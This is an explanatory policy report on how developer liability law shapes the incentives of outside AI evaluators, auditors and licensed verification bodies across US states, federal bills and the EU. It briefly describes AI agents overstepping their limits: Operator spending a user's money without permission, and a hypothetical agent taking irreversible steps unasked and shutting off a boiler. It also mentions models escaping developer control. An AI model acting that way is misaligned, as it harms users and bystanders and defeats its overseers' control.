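# Developer liability for AI systems and the incentives of independent evaluators

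## Why a developer who must answer for a system wants an outside evaluator

Developer liability law makes a company that builds an AI system pay for breaking safety rules or for harm the system causes. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and older law on accidents and faulty products also applies. These companies have a reason to bring in outside evaluators, because a judge, a regulator or a customer will discount a company's own claims about its systems. The people who most need an honest evaluation are often not the ones who commissioned it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that many evaluators are fairly small and so risk coming to depend on money from the companies whose products they assess.

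### What makes a developer answerable

"Named developer liability" is a description, not an established legal term. It covers any regime in which lawmakers identify a company, link it to a particular AI system, and set consequences for the company if something goes wrong.

Frontier AI laws identify the responsible company mostly by size. California's template, which other states have copied, uses thresholds of 10^26 computing operations in training and $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Tying a system to the company is harder, since several firms may have contributed to it. The Ohio Legislature's bill *H. B. No. 628* distinguishes the "developer", who develops a model or application, from the "deployer", who puts it into operation or makes it available to others. But a deployer may retrain a purchased model on its own data and so become a developer of the result,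 as the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The agency had heard good arguments for holding each responsible, since developers know the most about the model and make the early decisions, while deployers control the setting in which it does good or harm. Many commenters wanted responsibility to follow each company's role, which is sensible but still leaves much room for legal dispute after an accident.

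### Penalties and damages

The company may have to pay the state a penalty for breaking a duty, even if no one was hurt. It may also have to pay damages to compensate an injured person for a loss.

US frontier AI laws mostly impose penalties. California's law sets a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces (California Governor's Office, 2025). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the laws in California, Illinois and New York, and none of them creates a private right of action (a right for an injured person to sue under the statute). The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private suits, while California's does not, according to Wilson Sonsini. All three laws cap the penalty for an initial violation at a modest $1 million (DLA Piper, 2026), which is 0.2% of a year's revenue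 for a company that only just reaches the $500 million threshold.

Damages come from tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls tort liability an "ambient legal phenomenon," meaning it applies unless a statute removes it. An injured person has three main ways to seek damages.

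- **Negligence.** The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken, and this caused harm that it could have foreseen.
- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for the harm however careful it was.
- **Product defect.** The product itself was faulty. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, and liability for it is strict. A design defect affects every unit, and since the late 1990s the leading American guidance for judges has asked whether the design's risks outweighed its usefulness. Ball notes that this test works more like negligence. Most complaints about an AI model would presumably concern design, since every customer gets the same model.

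None of these routes is easy. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that American courts have usually treated software as a service and kept it outside product rules. Haykel also notes that AI has few settled standards of good practice, so a court has little to measure a developer's care against. An outside evaluator's report can give the court a basis for that judgment.

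A developer wants different things from an outside evaluator's report depending on the legal consequence it fears. If it could be penalised for skipping a required procedure, it needs proof that it followed the procedure. Under strict liability, proof of care is no defence, so the evaluator's main legal value is in finding faults in time to fix them. Under negligence, the developer wants both to learn about real dangers and to have a document that makes it look careful. A thorough evaluator serves both purposes unless the findings are bad, in which case the report can make the developer look careless.

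### Evaluation, audit and certification

The vocabulary in this field is loose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term, and an "evaluator" can be any outside body that tests, audits or certifies. But these are different activities, and a developer can pass one while failing another.

An evaluation tests the system. The evaluator gives a model tasks, tries to provoke dangerous behaviour and records what happens. An audit checks whether the developer did what the law, or its own published safety framework, requires. California's new auditing laws define a "covered AI audit" in roughly this way, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Certification is a formal statement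 that a system or a developer meets a standard. It reduces everything the evaluator learned to a yes or a no, which is easy for a customer or a court to use but hides most of the detail.

An auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its framework even when the framework was weak, and a tester can find something alarming that breaks no rule. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private evaluators and so has an obvious stake in the answer, argues for examining the models themselves. It compares this to crash-testing a car instead of auditing the company's paperwork. The comparison is fair up to a point, but crash tests work because engineers broadly agree on what a crash is, and an AI agent can fail in ways the tests don't cover.

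### One agent from release to lawsuit

Suppose a company called Halden sells an AI agent, a program that answers email, pays bills and changes settings in other software on its own. Haykel recounts how a similar agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission in February 2025, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards against that kind of irreversible step.

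Before release, Halden asks three testing firms for proposals and hires one called Corvid for a fixed fee. Both expect another contract when the next version comes out. Corvid runs the agent through 400 office tasks, and in six the agent takes an irreversible step without asking. Halden fixes four of these failures, and Corvid's final report describes the other two as minor. Corvid does not test the agent on heating systems because Halden left them out of the contract. No outsider has relied on the work yet, so at this stage only Halden can punish Corvid, by taking its business elsewhere. Halden has more reason to do that over a harsh report than over a lenient one.

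Halden then publishes a summary, and a landlord reads it and gives the agent control of an office building. The landlord is now relying on Corvid's report but neither chose Corvid nor paid it. If the summary is misleading, the landlord would naturally pursue Halden, which made the sale, and a regulator would probably start with Halden too.

In January the landlord tells the agent to cut the energy bill. The agent turns off the boiler in the empty building, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water destroys $200,000 of stock in the bookshop next door. The bookshop's owner has never heard of Halden or Corvid. She bears the loss even though she didn't choose the evaluator, pay it or rely on its work.

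Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, the century-old American product tester, to examine goods such as toasters, and the arrangement seems to work. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests that this is because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so buyers demand a serious test. Frontier AI differs because much of its risk falls on people who never bought it, and their preferences don't affect the developer's sales. Weil's argument concerns only market pressure, however. People who aren't customers can still put pressure on the developer if they can sue, which is a large part of the argument for liability.

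So the owner sues Halden for negligence. The disclaimers in Halden's terms of service bind the landlord, who accepted them, but not her. Halden's lawyers may blame the landlord for handing over the boiler. If the landlord were suing, this argument could end the case. Haykel counts five US jurisdictions where a claimant who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. Halden's lawyers then produce Corvid's report as evidence that Halden took reasonable care. The judge and jury are now relying on the report too, and Halden, which paid a modest fee for it, may save $200,000.

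If the report was wrong, it is hard to see who would make Corvid pay. Halden has a contract with Corvid but no reason to complain, since the report helped it. The bookshop's owner does have a complaint, but it is uncertain whether she could successfully sue Corvid directly without a contract. If Corvid held a government licence, the licensing body could revoke it. Otherwise, Corvid mainly risks damage to its reputation, and only if someone discovers the error.

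The scope of the tests matters a great deal. If Corvid had tested the heating controls and warned Halden about them, and Halden had released the agent anyway, the report would be the owner's best evidence, because it would prove that Halden could foresee the harm. Halden's lawyers can work this out before they sign the testing contract. Liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers and a reason to be careful about what it puts in writing, and it is not obvious in advance which reason is stronger.

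Four questions run through the story, and they apply to any arrangement for outside assessment:

1. Who chose the evaluator?
2. Who paid?
3. Who relied on the report?
4. Who can punish a false one?

In Halden's case, the answer to the first two questions is the developer, the answer to the third is nearly everyone else, and the fourth has no good answer. Lawmakers can change each of these separately. For example, a regulator could assign Corvid while Halden still paid, or Halden could still choose its evaluator while the bookshop's owner gained a right to sue Corvid.

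### Where the idea of licensed private evaluators came from

The best-known attempt to design such an arrangement for AI began with *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They argued that governments lack the money and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation leaves the public with no one to hold to account. In their model, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators who devise ways to reach them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence. Clark and Hadfield restated the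 model in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that a private regulator that sells its services to AI companies may help them cheat, and they devoted part of the paper to cases where private assessors had failed, including the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They argued that government's job would still get easier, because it could watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and rival regulators would have an incentive to expose one another. But they conceded that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. Weil objects that a public body would need expertise to second-guess the evaluators, and the lack of that expertise was the reason for using private evaluators. The strength of this objection seems to depend on the harm. An official can count burst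 pipes or car crashes without understanding the software, but frontier laws chiefly address catastrophes that have not happened, so there is nothing comparable to count.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the scheme voluntary and added a reward. A developer that earned certification from a licensed private body and passed a yearly audit would get a safe harbour, meaning conditional protection from liability. It would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked an evaluator's licence for negligence, every developer that evaluator had certified would lose this protection, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid lenient evaluators. This addresses the fourth question, though a government might hesitate to use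 a sanction that also removes protection from developers who did nothing wrong.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when his paper appeared and has since joined OpenAI (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. In its early outline, a state attorney general would license the private bodies, and certification would give developers a defence against tort claims for personal injury and property damage, which is broader than Ball's version. A safe harbour for misuse might not cover Halden's flood, since the landlord used the agent as intended, but a defence against property damage claims would. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a similar bill, offering civil immunity for certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By the time the governor signed a later version in September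 2026, the private bodies had become "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, the name now common in American bills. Senator McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

No mandatory audit regime for frontier AI has yet produced results. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, starting on January 1, 2028 at the earliest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The closest precedent within AI, a 2021 New York City law on hiring software, covers much simpler systems. Much of the evidence on how evaluators behave when the company they assess picks and pays them therefore comes from other industries, some of which have worked this way for decades.

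## What an outside assessment is worth to the developer in court

Halden, the invented company whose agent flooded the bookshop, will pay more for Corvid's report if a judge has to take it into account. In an ordinary American negligence suit, Halden can offer a favourable report as evidence that it took care, but the jury can disbelieve it. Meeting the standards of one's trade does not usually settle whether one took enough care either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a gale, because the tugs had no working radios. Few other owners supplied radios, but the judges thought that a whole trade could fall short of ordinary prudence.

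Halden also has to get the report in front of the jury. Because the report was written outside the courtroom, it is hearsay if Halden offers it to prove that the agent was safe. Halden would then normally need a witness from Corvid, and the owner's lawyer could ask that witness why nobody tested the heating controls. Halden could more easily use the report to show what its managers believed on release day.

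Legislators can change how much weight courts give the report. Suppose Halden's lawyers put its chance of losing a $200,000 claim at 60% without any report, which makes the expected loss $120,000. The invented percentages below show how the same report gains value as the rule changes. The last column is the fall in the chance of losing, multiplied by $200,000.

| Legal rule | Effect of a favourable report | Chance that Halden loses | Expected loss | Value of the report |
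|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formal weight | None | 60% | $120,000 | $0 |
| Admissible evidence of care | The jury may weigh it | 45% | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes care unless the owner disproves it | 25% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Full shield | The claim fails | 0% | $0 | $120,000 |

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the law's requirements. The attorney general had to show otherwise. In a private negligence suit, a presumption might add less than the table suggests, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness. It would mainly affect whether a judge lets a weak case reach the jury and what the judge tells the jurors.

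### Europe: liability without fault

The EU's AI Act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Another business can become the provider of a high-risk system, for example by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these until, at the latest, December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

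The AI Act works through fines and orders. Compensation comes mainly from the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lists software as a product, and its recitals treat an AI Act provider as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

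A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard for someone who cannot see inside the model. Courts must therefore presume a defect in certain situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court has ordered it to.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
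- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A certificate of conformity would help Halden rebut the one about safety rules, since it suggests that Halden broke none, but it isn't a complete defence. The court weighs compliance alongside other circumstances, such as foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Safety rules often set a minimum, so an agent can meet them all and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Compliance excuses the manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

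Manufacturers in most member states can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A good evaluator weakens this defence, because if Corvid's testers could find the fault with known methods, it was discoverable.

The bookshop's owner would get nothing under the directive. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, lost personal data and damaged property, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as a shop's stock. Someone living above the shop could claim for ruined furniture.

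Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so in a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on the older national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based AI claims in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

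### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has put the second row of the table into law. Legislators first added a verification pilot to Senate Bill 5 through an amendment that also removed a safe harbour programme, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). They then replaced the pilot with a new version in section 47 of House Bill 5222, which passed the House 145 to 5 and the Senate 35 to 1. The governor signed it on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026).

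The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a trial in which private IVOs check AI models against best practices for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the trial from 1 October 2027 until 31 March 2031 and can approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which risks it will cover, what level of each is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to accept the proposal. An approved IVO must report to the department every year and have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new intended use.

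A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model. The suit must also concern a harm or risk within the scope that the state approved. If Corvid had approval to verify agents against only privacy harms, Halden could not use its certificate in a flood case. The certificate is inadmissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general and state agencies, and it creates no presumption, inference or defence there.

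The developer loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, if it materially misrepresented information to the IVO, or if it failed to make a correction the IVO required. Some of these exceptions will be hard to apply. Halden left heating systems out of Corvid's contract, which narrowed the test without obviously misrepresenting anything. The two sides may be disputing recklessness itself, so a judge might have to form a view on it before deciding what the jury can see.

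The drafting is also a little odd, because in these cases the whole evidence rule "shall not apply". Read literally, that would lift the ban on using verification in state enforcement too. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) treats the clause as making the evidence inadmissible, which is surely what legislators meant. A harder problem is that the rule covers "verification or good standing" but does not mention a refusal or a suspension, so an injured person could try to introduce evidence of either under the ordinary rules.

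The state's commissioner of consumer protection can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval on any of five grounds:

- Its verification process is ineffective or misleading.
- It has broken the pilot's conditions.
- It is not really independent.
- A model it verified has caused the kind of harm that its programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in its methods.
- Its continued participation would not be in the public interest.

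Section 47 does not say what happens to existing verifications when an IVO loses its approval. Under Dean Ball's plan for private governance, by contrast, developers certified by a negligent evaluator would lose their protection.

Fathom, the pilot's main advocate, calls the framework voluntary, so developers will join only if they think it worth the trouble. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the state's business association, lists the pilot under "uncertainty for developers". The legal gain looks modest, because a developer could already try to offer an outside report as evidence of care, and the pilot mostly makes it more certain that a judge will admit one. It may also take years to learn how juries react to these reports. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts, and few injury suits reach a verdict that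 quickly.

### Certification as a complete defence

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have made certification much more useful to developers in court, by giving them a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The governor signed a later version, which set up a voluntary framework.

There is a reasonable case for the original shield. Developers have little reason to join a voluntary scheme that offers them nothing. A shield also lets a developer find out in advance how much care is enough and spend its money on that, instead of guessing what juries in fifty states will think of its precautions years later, when everyone knows what went wrong.

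But this certainty would leave the bookshop's owner with a $200,000 loss even if she could prove that Halden had been careless. Taking more care than the certificate required would also give a developer no extra legal protection. Since one approval could remove so much liability, developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

American law already gives some makers of medical devices this kind of protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that an approved device was unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration spent about 1,200 hours on each review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused similar protection to a device that came to market by a faster route. Reviewers on that route spent about 20 hours and mainly checked that the device resembled an older one. The Court was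 interpreting a particular statute, so these cases would not decide what an AI certificate is worth. Still, a claimant gives up less when a public agency has reviewed the product thoroughly. SB 813's certifiers would have been private bodies working on a technology with few settled tests.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would give a developer immunity without any outside assessment when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish its key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model and its limits, according to PYMNTS. The bill's text on Congress.wiki still allows state-law claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. The idea is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. Someone still has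 to check that the model card is true, but the developer has less reason to hire that person if publication alone brings immunity. The bill would not help Halden, since managing an office building is not a learned profession in the usual sense.

### Federal proposals to widen liability

Other federal proposals would make developers easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer broadly, as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product. Claimants could sue in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty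 (a specific promise about the product), or under a theory of strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That would tend to keep the case focused on the developer, and therefore on what its evaluators told it.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bookshop's owner is such a third party. The developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame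 unclear*. The draft is a discussion text, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service.

A rule like Trahan's would move the value of a favourable report towards the first row of the table. Corvid would still be worth hiring to find the heating fault before release, since fixing it would save Halden the whole $200,000. Hawley has a separate bill with Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents. Stanciuc says it would make a developer liable for doing too little to limit what its models can hack. A report on the developer's safeguards would therefore again be useful evidence of care.

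The Trump administration prefers liability under existing law to new safety rules, which leaves a lot for judges to work out. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful a developer has to be. Stanciuc reported a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that current law might hold no one liable. If no one is liable, a developer has no legal reason to pay for an outside assessment to use in its defence.

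English lawyers have been more confident that existing law can handle AI harms. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a non-binding legal statement on the subject. The taskforce takes the view that an AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies under the ordinary rules of contract and negligence. Under that approach, an outside assessment would be evidence of care, much as in an American negligence case.

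### When the report helps the other side

American lawsuits include discovery, a stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The bookshop's owner could ask for all of Corvid's test results, along with drafts and emails, and so find any warning about heating controls.

A warning received before an accident can be expensive for a company in court, as Ford found with the Pinto. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a car caught fire in a rear collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had sold the car without inexpensive fixes. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but the rules don't extend this protection to warnings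 received before the accident.

Lawyers can try to keep a report secret through legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine gives some protection to documents a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. The owner's lawyer could still ask a Halden engineer, under oath, whether the agent had ever turned off a boiler in testing. To improve its chances of keeping the report secret, Halden could have an outside law firm hire Corvid and receive the results.

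Having lawyers oversee an assessment does not always protect it from disclosure in court. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for similar services, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. A test that a developer runs before every release looks even more like ordinary business.

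Rulings of this kind affect what investigators write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. It reports that lawyers often direct the investigation and restrict contact between the investigators and the breached company. Lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations for better security, and increasingly told them to produce no written report. Some preferred investigators who did not already know the company's systems, because an existing relationship could weaken the claim to privilege. Lawyers also limited which company staff could see the findings, so the people responsible for fixing the problem could know less about it.

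Interviews can't show how common each practice is. A breach also differs from a product launch because lawyers handling a breach expect to be sued, while a developer testing a new model may have no particular lawsuit in mind. That could make developers' lawyers more relaxed about written findings. But it also makes work-product protection harder to claim, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to avoid putting the worst findings in writing.

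The risk of a bad report changes the sums in the table. Suppose a critical report would raise Halden's chance of losing from 60% to 90%, at an expected cost of $60,000, and let *q* be the chance that Corvid's report turns out badly. If a favourable report is merely evidence, worth $30,000, then commissioning one pays only if

30,000 × (1 − *q*) > 60,000 × *q*,

which means that *q* must be below one third. Under a rebuttable presumption the limit rises to about 54%, and under a full shield to two thirds. A stronger legal reward therefore makes a developer more willing to risk hearing bad news. The calculation leaves out Corvid's fee and the benefit of fixing what it finds, which could easily be the largest item.

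If Halden could hide every bad report behind privilege, the $60,000 would disappear and testing would pay at any value of *q*. But a court would see only the reports that Halden chose to show it. The law limits this selection. A party that relies on a privileged report usually gives up the privilege for that document, and a federal court can order it to disclose related material that should in fairness be considered with it. Even so, a jury has some reason to ask how many evaluations a developer commissioned before it received the one it brought to court.

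Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk a company faces when it looks for problems in its own system. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence in state enforcement if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The EU's Product Liability Directive instead discourages companies from withholding evidence. If a European manufacturer does so after a court order, its product is presumed defective. Neither rule does much about findings that were never written down.

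American courts have had little chance to decide how to treat evaluations of AI. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had to weigh the developer's safety testing.

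## Laws and bills that govern how evaluators are chosen, paid and punished

Lawmakers writing rules for AI evaluators usually let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Illinois, California, the EU and the sponsor of the main federal bill have all done this, with small exceptions. Their texts differ more over who must approve the evaluator, who reads the report first and what the evaluator loses if it is wrong.

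### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act's audit rules apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the act's rules on frameworks and public reporting.

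"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Halden's $200,000 flood is far too small to count. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

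The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. But no one has to approve the auditor, and frontier AI does not yet have standards comparable to those for auditing company accounts, so in the first years developers will largely decide who is competent and what a proper audit looks like.

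Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The act does not define "financial interest". The term can't include the audit fee, since auditors could then not be paid, so it presumably means things like shares and loans. A developer could still reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract, and perhaps with consulting work. The act also does not limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. Federal law, by comparison, requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years.

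The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are sensible for documents about biological weapons, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support its conclusions if someone challenges them later. The act also refers only to "materials", so an auditor who wants to interview staff or test the model directly may have to negotiate for that access.

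The lead auditor signs the final report, which must cover any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted copy. The developer decides what to remove, within limits set by the act, and must generally describe and justify each removal.

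A large developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act sets no penalty for auditors, and its rule against misleading statements doesn't cover them. An auditor could still be sued under existing law, because the act preserves those remedies and gives auditors no immunity. But the client is best placed to sue and, like Halden, would have little reason to.

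A developer that has broken its framework must pay an evaluator to document the breach, then send the findings to the official who can fine it. The publicity could hurt a company of this size more than the fine. A cautious developer can reduce the risk by making few firm promises in its framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte wants to replace much of this patchwork with federal rules. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

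The bill sorts companies into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier before it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model.
- **Large frontier developers** have also, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor every year.
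- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must also hire a licensed IVO.

To register, a large developer gives its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and pays a fee. Operating a frontier model without a current registration carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. Illinois will run a similar register from 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 a day.

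The bill's rules for the compliance audit follow the Illinois act almost word for word. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence, and the same two limits on money apply. The bill gives the auditor broader access than the Illinois act does, covering staff and computer systems as well as documents. But the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, while an Illinois auditor also checks the developer's public reporting. The bill is unclear about what the government sees, because one clause requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy of the report and another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

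#### What a licensed IVO would do

The IVO has a harder job than the compliance auditor, because it must decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The bill treats them as good enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the developer passes when

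*B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The developer would pass the test as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 5%, which is a very high risk. Regulations could set a stricter test, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and much of the information about benefits would come from the developer. An IVO that wanted to please its client could choose convenient estimates without writing anything false.

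A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep up with new models. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is difficult for an organisation whose clients are all AI companies. The bill leaves the details of this requirement to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. It expressly bans financial interests and results-based pay only in its part on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would need to write equivalent rules for IVOs.

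The market would be tiny, because probably no more than about ten companies are large enough to need an IVO. If three IVOs shared six clients equally, an IVO would lose half its income if one client left. The duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for clients. If no applicant is good enough, the duty never begins. If only one qualifies, developers can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, but the government can't easily close it down. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

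The IVO must report at least every six months, and the process runs as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

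The requirement to send the report to the developer and officials at the same time may be the most useful rule in the bill. Under the Illinois act, the developer receives the report first and the state gets a redacted version. Under this bill, the developer cannot suppress a final report or push for milder findings before officials read it. However, the bill does not stop an IVO from showing its client a draft, and a regulation would have to address that.

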